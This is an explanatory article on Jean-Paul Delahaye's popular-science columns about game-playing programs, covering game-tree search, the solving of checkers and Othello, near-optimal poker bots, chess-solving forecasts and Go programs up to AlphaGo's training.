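# Jean-Paul Delahaye's columns on game-playing programs, from Chinook to AlphaGo

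## Delahaye's column and how a program plays a board game

Jean-Paul Delahaye is a French mathematician and computer scientist, professor emeritus at the University of Lille, who writes the column "Logique et calcul" ("Logic and calculation") in the popular science monthly Pour la Science. The column's subjects include arithmetic, paradoxes and cryptography, and it has returned over the years to how computers play games, as programs overtook people at checkers, chess, poker and Go. Delahaye distinguishes beating every human player from playing perfectly, two achievements that news reports tend to conflate. More recently he has written about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

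### The column and its author

Delahaye (2015) described his career in *Une interview de Jean-Paul Delahaye*, an interview with *1024*, the bulletin of the French computer science society. He trained as a mathematician, took his state doctorate in 1982 and then moved towards computer science. His research has covered numerical analysis, logic programming, bioinformatics, the computational theory of games and Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He came to each of the last two subjects by first writing a popular article about it.

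Delahaye wrote his first popular articles around 1980, for mathematics teachers' magazines. In October 1990 he sent an article to Pour la Science, where he knew nobody. The magazine telephoned a few days later, worked on the text with him and published it in January 1991. He then wrote for it once a quarter, later every two months, and from 1998 every month. By early 2015 he had written about 250 articles. The column had its name before it became monthly, since *Le Jeu de la vie, toujours vivant*, his article on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, appeared under that name in March 1996.

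Delahaye chooses his subjects alone and is happy with a journalist's description of his work as "intellectual tourism". An article takes him about 40 hours. He often contacts the researchers whose work he reports and, when he can, asks them to read the text before it appears. He writes partly for personal reasons, since he enjoys it and noticed that hardly anybody reads research articles while many people read popular ones. He also thinks that extreme specialisation is bad for research, that new ideas should reach colleagues in other disciplines as well as the public, and that taxpayers have a right to know what researchers do.

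Delahaye has worked with some of the games researchers he writes about. In 2008 he wrote about Julien Lemoine, a mathematics teacher, and Simon Viennot, a computer engineer, who had broken the records for solving the pencil-and-paper game Sprouts. Both defended doctoral theses at Lille in November 2011. Delahaye co-supervised Lemoine's *Méthodes algorithmiques pour la résolution des jeux combinatoires* and supervised Viennot's *Programme modulaire pour la résolution des jeux combinatoires*. These ties are relevant wherever he relies on their forecasts.

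His columns on games and the programs that play them, with two later ones on AI in general, include:

- September 2008: Sprouts, and a program that works out which player wins it, in Pour la Science's *Le jeu des pousses* (2008). Delahaye mentions there that he had dealt with checkers in January of the same year.
- March 2009: Nim and the mathematics of simple two-player games, in Delahaye's *Stratégies magiques au pays de Nim* (2009).
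- January 2014: computer tournaments between strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties each choose to cooperate or to betray, in Pour la Science (2014).
- July 2015: two-player poker, and a program that plays one popular form of it almost perfectly.
- January 2024: large language models, in Delahaye's *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage* (2024).
- September 2025: neural networks, the basis of most recent progress in AI, and the older approach that builds programs from explicit rules, in Delahaye's *IA connexionniste et IA symbolique* (2025).

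### Complete information and the game tree

Checkers, chess and Go are games of complete information, which means that nothing is hidden from the players, and they involve no chance. In poker, by contrast, the deal is random and each player holds cards that the others cannot see.

Delahaye explained in Pour la Science in 2008 that in a game like checkers, chess or Go, either the first player can force a win, the second player can, or each can force at least a draw. The rules alone determine which of these is true, even if nobody knows the answer.

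One way to find the answer is to draw the game tree, as Lemoine and Viennot (2015) do for tic-tac-toe in *Il n’est pas impossible de résoudre le jeu d’échecs*. The starting position, an empty grid, goes at the top. Branches lead from it to each position that one move can produce, then from each of those to every position after the reply, and so on until play is over. The first player has 9 moves, the second 8, the first then 7, and so on, which would make 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 games if every game filled the grid. But play stops as soon as somebody completes a line, so there are only 255,168.

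At the ends of the branches the result is plain to see. Every other result follows by working back up the tree:

- If at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, the position is won.
- If no move does that but some move leads to a draw, the position is drawn.
- If every move gives the opponent a won position, the position is lost.

These rules, applied up to the top of the game tree, give the result of the game when neither side makes a mistake. They are the simplest form of minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst possible outcome is best.

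One good move is enough to prove that a position is won, so a program that finds it can ignore all the other moves. Trying the right move early therefore matters a great deal, as the game of Sprouts shows. Players take turns joining dots with curves that may not cross, adding a new dot on each curve, and whoever cannot move loses. In 1967 Conway, one of the game's two inventors, and the columnist Martin Gardner believed that even the most powerful computers could not work out the game that starts from eight dots. A program at Carnegie Mellon University reached eleven in 1991. Lemoine and Viennot then solved every case up to 32, partly by using a better notation and partly by watching the search and telling the program which positions to abandon and which to pursue. Their proof for 17 dots needs a list of only 499 lost positions, whereas the 1991 program needed 116,299 for 11 dots. They also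 tried to automate these choices, without success. Delahaye considered this a problem for artificial intelligence, but added that nothing showed programmers would never solve it.

### Scoring positions and pruning the tree

No program can follow every line of a chess game from the opening to the end. It looks a certain number of moves ahead, stops, and scores each position it has reached using an evaluation function, which is a formula or neural network. A crude evaluation function for chess might add up the values of the pieces on each side. Minimax then runs as before, with scores in place of wins, draws and losses. The program takes the highest available score on its own turns and assumes the lowest on the opponent's. Because the scores are estimates, a flawless search can still pick a bad move if the evaluation function misjudges the positions where the search stops.

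Suppose the program has three moves, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Scores after the two replies | Score the program can count on |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 5 | 3 |
| Second | 2, 9 | 2 |
| Third | 0, 1 | 0 |

The highest score in the table is 9, but the opponent will not allow it. The three moves are worth 3, 2 and 0 against good replies, so the program plays the first.

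The program can reach the same decision by looking at only four of the six scores. The first move's two scores show that it can get 3. On the second move, the first reply it checks gives a 2. The opponent can therefore hold that move to 2 or less, which is worse than 3, so the program skips the other reply, the 9. On the third move it finds the 0 and skips the 1 for the same reason.

This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. Bouzy, Cazenave and colleagues (2010) describe the general procedure in *Jeux*. The program carries two bounds through the tree. Alpha is the score it can already guarantee for itself, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already limit it. Alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity, and they move closer together as the search proceeds. In the example, alpha rises to 3 after the first move, and the 2 and the 0 are both below it. In a deeper tree, the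 program can also use beta to apply the same reasoning from the opponent's side.

If every position offers b moves and the program looks d moves ahead, plain minimax visits about bᵈ positions. Alpha-beta can reduce this to roughly twice the square root of that number. With 35 moves per position, a common estimate for chess, and a search of six moves, three by each side, minimax visits 1.8 billion positions and alpha-beta at its best visits about 86,000. Alpha-beta can therefore let a program look almost twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

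That is the best case, and it requires the program to try good moves first. If the program in the example had tried the third move, then the second, then the first, it would have had to read all six scores. Programmers therefore work hard on the search order. In one common method, iterative deepening, the program searches one move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out, and in each round it first tries the move that looked best in the round before. A search to a fixed depth may also stop halfway through an exchange of pieces, when the score means little. Bouzy and colleagues describe a remedy in which the program keeps following urgent moves until the position is calm enough to score.

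### Positions and games

Two games can reach the same position through different sequences of moves. In chess, White can bring out the king's knight and then the queen's knight, or the reverse, and if Black makes the same move in between, the board ends up identical. A program that stores the result for each position it has analysed can look up that result when the position recurs. Lemoine and Viennot count 255,168 games of tic-tac-toe, which pass through only 5,478 positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images are treated as the same.

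The number of possible positions in a game is easy to confuse with the number of ways to play it, but for larger games the two differ vastly. Delahaye's figure for chess, 10¹²⁰, is the number of possible games. It comes from a 1950 article by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who assumed about a thousand ways to play each pair of moves and forty pairs in a game. Shannon also estimated that chess has about 10⁴³ positions. He left out captures and promotions, which lowers the estimate, and included some impossible arrangements, which raises it. Lemoine and Viennot report that later work supports his estimate fairly well and puts the true number below 10⁴⁶.

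Checkers, in the English and American version on an 8 × 8 board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, according to both Plus' *Game over for checkers* (2007) and The Wilson Quarterly's *The Checkers Terminator* (2008). A full Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², some of which the rules forbid. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 4 × 10³⁸ for the 9 × 9 board used for short games, which is not so far from the number of positions in full-size chess.

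Listing every game of chess is impossible. Lemoine and Viennot imagine a computer that examines three trillion finished games a second. It would get through barely 10²⁰ games in a year, so examining all 10¹²⁰ would take some 10¹⁰⁰ years. Storing positions instead of replaying games is a far smaller task, but it is still impossible for chess. They estimate that all the world's computers could store around 10²⁰ bytes in 2015, while chess has 10⁴³ positions. Checkers is much closer to what machines can handle.

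A large game can still be easy. Lemoine and Viennot invent a silly example in which two players take turns placing pawns on an empty chessboard, and the first to put down all eight wins. The game has more than 10¹⁸ positions, but we can tell without any search that White always wins because White starts.

Nim is a more serious case. Players take as many matches as they like from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. The American mathematician Charles Bouton found the complete solution in 1901. As Delahaye explains it, the player writes the size of each row in binary and adds the columns without carrying. With rows of 11, 9 and 7 matches, the sum is this:

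| Row | Binary |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1011 |
| 9 | 1001 |
| 7 | 0111 |
| Sum without carrying | 0101 |

If the sum is not zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here that means taking five matches from the row of seven, leaving 11, 9 and 2. Any move the opponent then makes will make the sum nonzero, and the player can return it to zero each time until no matches remain. The rule is simple enough for a purpose-built machine, and the British company Ferranti showed one in London in 1951. It could play only Nim, and the public was more interested in its flashing lights than in playing against it.

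Nobody has found a rule like Bouton's for chess or Go, so programs have to search. In Go, the search is difficult both because the tree is large and because positions are hard to evaluate. An expert can easily write a function that estimates who is winning in chess or checkers, but Bouzy and colleagues noted in 2010 that no such function existed for Go. Without one, alpha-beta has no reliable scores to compare at the ends of its branches.

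## Beating people and playing perfectly: checkers and poker

A program can beat every human player and still make mistakes. Delahaye opened his July 2015 column with this point, distinguishing two ways for a computer to solve a two-player game. In what he calls "résolution faible" (weak solution), the program beats every human opponent, though he noted that people might catch up. In "résolution forte" (strong solution), the program plays optimally, so nobody can beat it. "Superhuman play" and "perfect play" are safer English names, since games researchers already use "weakly solved" and "strongly solved" in another sense.

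The researchers' scale goes back to a 1994 thesis by Victor Allis:

| Term | What is known | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weakly solved | The result of best play from the starting position, but no strategy for achieving it | Hex on large boards, a win for the first player |
| Weakly solved | The result, and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position | Go-Moku, a win for the first player |
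| Strongly solved | The result of every position that can arise | Awari |

Superhuman play has no place on this scale, because a program may beat everybody while the true result of the game remains unknown. What Delahaye calls perfect play is close to what the researchers call weakly solved, so Chinook's solution of checkers can be "strong" in his column and "weak" in its creators' paper.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

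Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, started the Chinook project in 1989. He had already written a top chess program, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, but IBM was about to put far greater resources into its own program, Deep Blue. Schaeffer turned to checkers, thinking he could solve it, which he later called naive. He soon found that there were too many positions for his 16 megabytes of memory, so he set out to beat the champion instead.

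The champion was Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Tinsley once compared chess to "a limitless ocean" and checkers to "a bottomless well". Chinook earned the right to challenge for the title in 1990, but the American and English federations at first refused to sanction the match, and Tinsley resigned as champion. The two met in 1992. Chinook won two games but forfeited another because of computer glitches, and Tinsley led 3–2 with two games left in the 40-game match. Hoping to catch up, Schaeffer then set the program to play aggressively, and it lost again.

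In the 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and Chinook took the title by default. Tinsley died of pancreatic cancer eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but nobody could say whether it was better than Tinsley had been. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) point out in *Checkers Is Solved* that a proof could settle the matter. If checkers is a draw and Chinook plays perfectly, it will never lose, whereas even Tinsley occasionally made a losing mistake.

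### How the proof works

The team worked from both the start and the end of the game. Working backwards from the end, they first listed every position with one piece on the board, where the side with the piece has won. They then took every position with two pieces and followed the play until it reached a one-piece position, whose result they already knew, or repeated itself, which is a draw. They did the same for three pieces, and so on up to ten. The resulting endgame database holds the correct result for 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The part with up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996. When the team restarted the project in 2001, they repeated that work in a month on better computers.

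Working forwards, a second program looked for lines of play from the opening that end in the database. Checkers helps here because captures are compulsory, so pieces leave the board quickly. This program kept a record of the unfinished proof and repeatedly chose the positions that seemed likely to settle the question with the least effort. It sent these to an average of 50 computers, which worked on each position in two ways:

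- Chinook itself searched the position for about 15 seconds with alpha-beta, usually looking 17 to 23 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately.
- If that proved nothing, a second search tried for another 100 seconds to establish a win, a loss or a draw, or at least to rule one of them out.

Chinook's evaluation function still guided the work, but its scores could not count as proof. At first the program treated any position with a clearly good or bad score as won or lost, which gave it an outline of the proof. It then raised the score threshold step by step and replaced these guesses with proven results, until no guesses were left.

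The outcome was a draw, as grandmasters had expected for decades. The team needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings, since the others were duplicates or could not affect the answer. The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions. The search and the database together covered less than a millionth of all the positions in checkers.

The opening in which Black moves from square 9 to 13, in the standard numbering, shows how the proof could leave out so much. White has seven replies. The team proved that one of them, 22 to 17, leads to a draw. For the other six, it proved only that Black can get at least a draw. That is enough to show that the opening leads to a draw, because White has no reason to choose a reply that might be worse. But if White does choose one, the proof does not establish whether Black can win.

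The two descriptions of the result differ mainly on what happens when the opponent makes a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues claim a strategy that never loses from the starting position, with either colour, but they note that the proof may not show how to take advantage of a losing mistake. In his 2015 column, Delahaye goes further and says that Chinook will win if its opponent makes mistakes. In practice it often will, because it is a very strong player, but the proof guarantees only a draw. Delahaye's January 2008 column on checkers was called *La fin des dames anglaises ?* ("The end of English draughts?"). Strongly solving checkers would mean storing the result of every position, which Schaeffer and colleagues estimated would take about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression. That was impractical in 2007.

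The solution also does little to help people play checkers better. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, told Scientific American that the program can find the winning moves but cannot "explain" them. Jaap van den Herik, a Dutch computer scientist who had examined the details, thought players would gain little until researchers translated the results into rules people can follow.

### Did Polaris beat every human at poker?

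Poker adds luck and hidden cards, so even a perfect player will lose many hands. Delahaye therefore extends his notions of superhuman and perfect play to results over a long series of hands. A program is superhuman if it beats every human over enough hands for good and bad luck to balance out. It plays perfectly if nobody can improve it, in which case it at least breaks even against any imaginable opponent over enough hands.

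He applies these definitions to heads-up limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two players, and "limit" means that the bet sizes and the number of raises are fixed. Each player receives two private cards. Five shared cards then appear on the table in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold at any time and give up the pot. If neither player folds, the best five-card hand wins it.

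Delahaye dates superhuman play in this form of poker to 2008, when the University of Alberta's program Polaris faced professionals in Las Vegas and online. It won three series, lost two and drew one. That narrow margin is weak evidence that the program could beat every human.

*Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016), a doctoral thesis by one of the program's developers, describes the matches in detail. Polaris faced seven opponents (Delahaye counts six), who played in pairs. In each match, two professionals in separate rooms each played 500 hands against their own copy of Polaris. Both rooms used the same deals, but each professional held the cards that Polaris held in the other room, which cancelled out some of the luck. To win, a side needed a combined lead of 25 big blinds. The big blind is the basic unit of the stakes, and here it was $1,000.

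Luck still played a large part. In the first match, Matt Hawrilenko won $199,500 while his partner IJay Palansky lost $174,000, according to results from Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (CPRG, 2008). The humans won the match by $25,500, only $500 more than they needed. Over all six matches, the professionals lost a total of $195,000.

None of the six results was statistically significant. Johanson later reanalysed the hands with a method that uses knowledge of the program's own strategy to remove much of the remaining luck. He concluded with 95% confidence that Polaris had won through skill. The same analysis suggested that Polaris had also been more likely to win in 2007, when it narrowly lost to the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. They finished $395 ahead at stakes of $10 and $20, and the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* says this result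 showed no significant difference in skill.

Polaris was therefore probably better than the people it played. That is not enough to meet Delahaye's definition, and no professional played more than 1,500 hands against it in 2008. Johanson makes the more modest claim that this was the first time a program had defeated expert players in a meaningful poker match.

### Bluffing with three cards

Delahaye explains perfect play in poker by starting with a much smaller game, rock-paper-scissors. A player who always chooses rock, or is predictable in any other way, will lose to anyone who notices. The best strategy is to choose at random, giving each option a one-in-three chance, which no opponent can beat in the long run. Optimal play in such games is a set of probabilities, whereas in checkers a single good move is enough.

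He then works through a game with three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Players A and B each put one euro in the pot and receive one card. A can give up and lose that euro, or bet a second one. If A bets, B can give up and lose one euro, or call by adding a second. If B calls, they show their cards, and the player with the lower card loses two euros.

Most decisions are easy. A player holding the 3 should always put in the second euro, and B should always give up with the 1. A should bet with the 2. B will then give up with the 1 and call with the 3, so A loses half a euro on average instead of the whole euro A would lose by giving up.

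Two decisions remain. Let p be the probability that A bluffs by betting with the 1, and q the probability that B calls with the 2. The six possible deals are equally likely:

| A's card | B's card | A's average gain, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2pq + p(1 − q) − (1 − p) |
| 1 | 3 | −2p − (1 − p) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2q + (1 − q) |

In the first row, A loses two euros if B calls the bluff, wins one if B gives up, and loses one by not bluffing. Adding the six rows and dividing by six gives A's average gain per hand:

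−(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3)/2 − 1/9

If p is 1/3, the first term disappears, and A loses 1/9 of a euro per hand whatever B does. If A never bluffs, B can respond by never calling with the 2, and A's loss grows to 1/6. If A always bluffs, B can always call, and A's loss is 1/3. By the same reasoning, B should call one time in three. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing alone. Since A is always at a disadvantage, the players have to alternate roles for the game to be fair.

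To check the bluffing rate, suppose B holds the 2 and A bets. When A bluffs one time in three, three out of four such bets come from the 3 and one from the 1. If B calls all four, B loses six euros and wins two, for a net loss of four. Giving up all four times also costs four euros, so knowing exactly how often A bluffs doesn't help B.

This is why Delahaye says that bluffing is not a matter of psychology. The rules and the stakes determine how often A should bluff, and A only has to make sure that B cannot predict which bets are bluffs. A does not need to guess what B is thinking.

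### Cepheus and "essentially" solving poker

In January 2015 Michael Bowling's team at Alberta announced Cepheus, a strategy for the full game of heads-up limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts 3.19 × 10¹⁴ situations in which a player has to make a decision. Removing those that are equivalent by symmetry leaves 1.38 × 10¹³. Delahaye gives the larger number but says that it already leaves out the equivalent situations. The smaller count is a few hundred times the 3.8 × 10¹⁰ situations in the largest simplified version solved by 2012. Delahaye puts this factor at almost 10,000.

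The team used a form of counterfactual regret minimization, a method from 2007. The program plays against itself, starting without any knowledge of good strategy. At each decision it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the program's actual play. It chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If raising has a regret of 3, calling has 1 and folding has a negative total, the program raises three times in four and calls otherwise. As both sides keep adjusting this way, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

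In the team's version, CFR+, a regret never falls below zero. The program can therefore return to an action that did badly early on as soon as it proves useful, without first having to offset a large negative total. It also went through the entire game on each pass, whereas earlier versions usually sampled parts of it. It ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. One pass took 61 minutes on average, and all 1,579 took 68.5 days, which would be about 900 years on a single core. Storing the numbers would have required 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to less than 11.

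Cepheus is not exactly optimal. An opponent who knew its strategy and played the best possible replies would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Delahaye therefore writes that the game is solved "to within epsilon", using the Greek letter that usually stands for a small gap. To decide how small the gap had to be, Bowling and colleagues imagined somebody playing this best counterstrategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by around five big blinds, enough that even after a lifetime of play this ideal opponent would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind.

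They therefore claim that the game is "essentially weakly solved". They did not aim for "strongly solved" because the term has no clear meaning in poker. A checkers position has one correct result, but the value of a position in the middle of a poker hand depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which depends on how the opponent has been playing.

Delahaye calls the result a "résolution forte" and considers the gap unimportant, partly because exact probabilities would require infinite precision. That reason is doubtful, because a finite game of this kind with ordinary stakes always has an optimal strategy whose probabilities are exact fractions, such as the 1/3 in three-card poker. Linear programming, an older method, can find that strategy in small games. The obstacle in the full game is the size of the calculation. His other reason, that nobody could notice the difference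 in a lifetime, is stronger.

Cepheus also let researchers see how far earlier programs were from perfect play. The figures below, from Bowling and colleagues, are losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Hyperborean was the Alberta group's entry in annual computer poker competitions.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
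| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

A professional hopes to win about 50 from a weaker player. An opponent able to find the weaknesses in the version of Polaris that beat the professionals in 2008 could have won nearly five times as much. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was far easier to exploit, which match results alone would not have revealed.

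Unlike the checkers proof, the strategy contained lessons for strong players. It almost never calls as its first action, which supports the conventional advice to raise or fold. When the opponent is the dealer, it plays more weak hands than most people do. It also confirmed that the dealer has an advantage, worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

### Perfect play does not punish every mistake

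Delahaye ends his column by noting that an "optimal" strategy does not always win the most. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random only breaks even on average against somebody who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every time. Cepheus has the same limitation, since it does not adapt to its opponent. Polaris did adapt, by switching between several prepared strategies according to how each would have done in recent hands. Delahaye suspects that in a tournament with many weak players, Polaris would earn more on average than Cepheus, even though Cepheus would lose to nobody.

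He offers no measurements, but an episode from the 2007 match is consistent with his claim. In the only one of its four sessions that Polaris won, it used an aggressive strategy that was deliberately not an equilibrium. Johanson reports that Laak and Eslami found this strategy much harder to play against than the more carefully balanced one used in two other sessions. This also shows that Delahaye's definition of perfect play in poker, a program that nobody can improve, is too broad. Nobody can noticeably improve Cepheus's guarantee against the best opponents, but it could win more against poor ones.

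The issue also arises in games without luck or hidden cards. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) uses a further level, "ultra-strongly solved", for strategies that improve the chances of beating the theoretical result against a fallible opponent. Many theoretically drawn positions in Nine Men's Morris are difficult for one player in practice, because a single small mistake loses the game.

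The best-known game to be solved since Delahaye's column is Othello, in which players flip each other's discs on an 8 × 8 board. Schaeffer and colleagues had predicted in 2007 that it would be the next popular game to be solved. Takizawa's *Othello is Solved* (2023) showed that it too is a draw with best play. Othello has around 10²⁸ positions, some 20 million times as many as checkers.

Takizawa, a researcher at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, began with the nearly three million positions that have 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same. The existing program Edax estimated the result of each. Takizawa then selected 2,587 positions whose estimates, if all correct, would prove that the game is a draw, and confirmed all of them by solving about 1.5 billion later positions, with 36 empty squares, and searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total.

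Othello is now weakly solved, and Takizawa's program will always win or draw. Like the checkers program, it is not guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. Takizawa proposes the name "semi-strong solving" for creating a program that would always find the best move, and leaves that task for future work.

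## Chess after Deep Blue and Go up to AlphaZero

Chess has about 10¹⁵ times as many positions as Othello and remains unsolved in 2026. But in his July 2015 column, Delahaye wrote that machines had been better than every human player since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and that people had hardly any hope of reversing this. He judged that Go programs had not yet reached that level, but they did within two years.

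### Deep Blue

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Deep Blue relied on alpha-beta search and an evaluation function, running on hardware that IBM had built for chess. Its creators, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), describe the machine in *Deep Blue*. Its 30 processors controlled 480 chess chips. The processors searched the upper part of the game tree and the chips searched the last few moves, and together they examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. In three minutes Deep Blue typically looked about 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines much further. Its evaluation function used some 8,000 features of a position, such as pinned pieces and king safety. The developers chose these features themselves and set most of their weights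 by hand.

Winning a six-game match by a single point is weak evidence that a program can beat everybody. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002. Lemoine and Viennot write that the best players could still compete for a few years after 1997, and they consider the matter settled only from 2006, when Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz. Delahaye's date is therefore probably some years too early, but he was right that humans would not regain the lead, as chess programs have only moved further ahead.

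### Could chess be solved by 2037?

Delahaye reported that most specialists did not expect perfect play at chess in the foreseeable future, but that Lemoine and Viennot thought it would probably take about twenty years. Delahaye had co-supervised Lemoine's doctoral thesis. He also cited the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave's opinion that perfect play would lead to a draw.

Lemoine and Viennot published their argument in the same month. A proof can ignore nearly all of Shannon's 10¹²⁰ possible games, a figure sceptics often cite. To prove that White wins, a program needs only one good move at each of White's turns, although it must deal with every reply by Black. If each position offers n moves, the proof grows n times larger only on Black's moves, so its final size is roughly the square root of the size of the full tree.

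Proving that a game is a draw requires one proof that the first player can avoid losing and another that the second player can. For tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 positions in all, Lemoine and Viennot need only 13 positions for the first proof and 48 for the second.

For chess, they start from 10⁴⁰ positions, which gives a proof of about 10²⁰. This is generous rounding. They put the number of positions at 10⁴³ elsewhere in the article, and its square root is about thirty times larger. They then refine the estimate in three ways:

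- A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, but many lead to positions that the game could also have reached by another route. Over the first ten moves, the number of different positions grows only about ninefold with each move. The model has 18 moves per position and assumes that half of the resulting positions are duplicates.
- Some lines end early in checkmate, and a program with several winning moves can choose the one that is easiest to prove.
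- No program always tries the right move first. The model assumes that it examines one useless move, on average, before finding a winning one.

With perfect move choice, the model requires 3.1 × 10¹² positions. The useless moves raise this to 7.1 × 10¹⁸, more than two million times as many. By the same formula, two useless moves instead of one would push the total above 10²², so the result is very sensitive to this assumption. Lemoine and Viennot acknowledge that their value is somewhat artificial. They think they have probably overestimated both how many positions the useless moves add and how many the duplicates remove, and they settle on a range of 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰.

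The 2037 estimate is extrapolated from checkers, which took about 10¹⁴ positions to solve in 2007. If computers become ten times more powerful every five years, they will be able to handle 10²⁰ positions by 2037. Lemoine and Viennot call the date imprecise and add that better methods could bring it forward.

Other specialists were far more pessimistic. Lemoine and Viennot cite a 2002 survey in which Jaap van den Herik and two colleagues described chess as unsolvable by any method. They also quote Schaeffer, who said after solving checkers that even trying to solve chess would take a major advance such as quantum computers.

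The 2023 Othello proof allows a check that was not possible in 2015. The counts below show a clear pattern, although they are not perfectly comparable, because the chess figure covers stored positions and the others cover searched positions.

| Game | Possible positions | Square root | Size of the proof search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
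| Chess | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ (forecast) |

The weak part of the forecast for chess is the estimated size of the proof. Both completed proofs took thousands of times more work than the square root suggests, while the forecast for chess is below the square root. If chess were like the other two games, solving it would require searching more than 10²⁵ positions, and the same rate of progress in computing would put the solution in the 2060s. That rate has held up well. It implied that a search as large as Othello's would become possible around 2028, and the proof came five years earlier.

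Working backwards from the end of the game will not solve chess, because a game starts with 32 pieces and the tables grow too quickly as pieces are added. In 2015 Lemoine and Viennot wrote that the tables for all positions with up to six pieces took up just over one terabyte, and they expected about a hundred terabytes for seven pieces. Complete seven-piece tables now exist.

### Why Go was harder

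In July 2015 Delahaye wrote that good Go players "dominate the best programs without too much trouble". Lemoine and Viennot rated the programs slightly higher that month, saying that programs had recently reached the level of very good players but were still below the best.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround more territory than the opponent. Franco (2025), in *L'IA championne des jeux d'échecs et de Go (partie 2)*, gives two reasons why the methods that worked for chess failed for Go. A Go player has more than 300 possible moves at most turns, compared with about 38 in chess. An evaluation function is also hard to write, because the number of stones matters much less than their positions relative to one another.

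### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can estimate who is winning without an evaluation function by playing the rest of the game many times with random moves and counting the wins. Cauwet and Teytaud, in *Human vs Machine*, date this approach to 1993. The important advance came in 2006, when programmers combined it with a game tree that grows mainly towards the promising moves. As Franco explains, the program repeats four steps:

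1. It starts from the current position and follows moves it has already tried, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. It adds one untried move to the tree.
3. It plays the game to the end from there with random moves.
4. It adds the result to the totals of every position it passed through on the way.

In Franco's version, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose the program has two possible moves, A and B. A random game after A ends in a win, and one after B ends in a loss. Two more games after A, each starting with a different reply, end in a draw and a win. A now averages 2/3 over three games, and B has −1 from one game.

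The program should spend most of its time on A, but a single random game is a poor reason to give up on B. A formula called UCT balances the two. It gives each move this score:

average result + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of games tried after the move, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The second term is large for moves that the program has rarely tried. Move A scores 1.63 and B scores 0.67, so the program looks further into A. B's score rises as N grows. If A kept its average of 2/3, the program would return to B after trying A 14 times.

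When time runs out, the program in Franco's account plays the move with the best average. With unlimited time and memory, the method would reach the same answer as minimax.

*Exploration exploitation in Go* introduced MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT. MoGo became one of the strongest programs on the small 9 × 9 board. According to Cauwet and Teytaud, French programs won the first games against professionals between 2007 and 2013, on that board or with a handicap on the full one. Programmers improved their random games by adding patterns learned from strong players. Professionals still thought programs would take another 10 or 20 years to catch up on the full board, according to Cazenave and Knippel in *Un programme de go a battu un joueur professionnel*.

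### AlphaGo

Random games take time to play and may look nothing like games between good players. AlphaGo, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, reduced both problems with artificial neural networks, which are large formulas whose numerical weights a computer adjusts until the formulas give the desired outputs. Cazenave and Knippel describe AlphaGo's training in three phases.

In the first phase, a 13-layer network learned to predict the moves of strong players from 30 million positions in games played on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the move played in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier method.

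The network then played against different versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the original in 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program at the level of a good club player.

The third phase produced the evaluation function that Go programs had lacked. A separate network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. It was trained on 30 million new positions from AlphaGo's games against itself, along with the results of those games.

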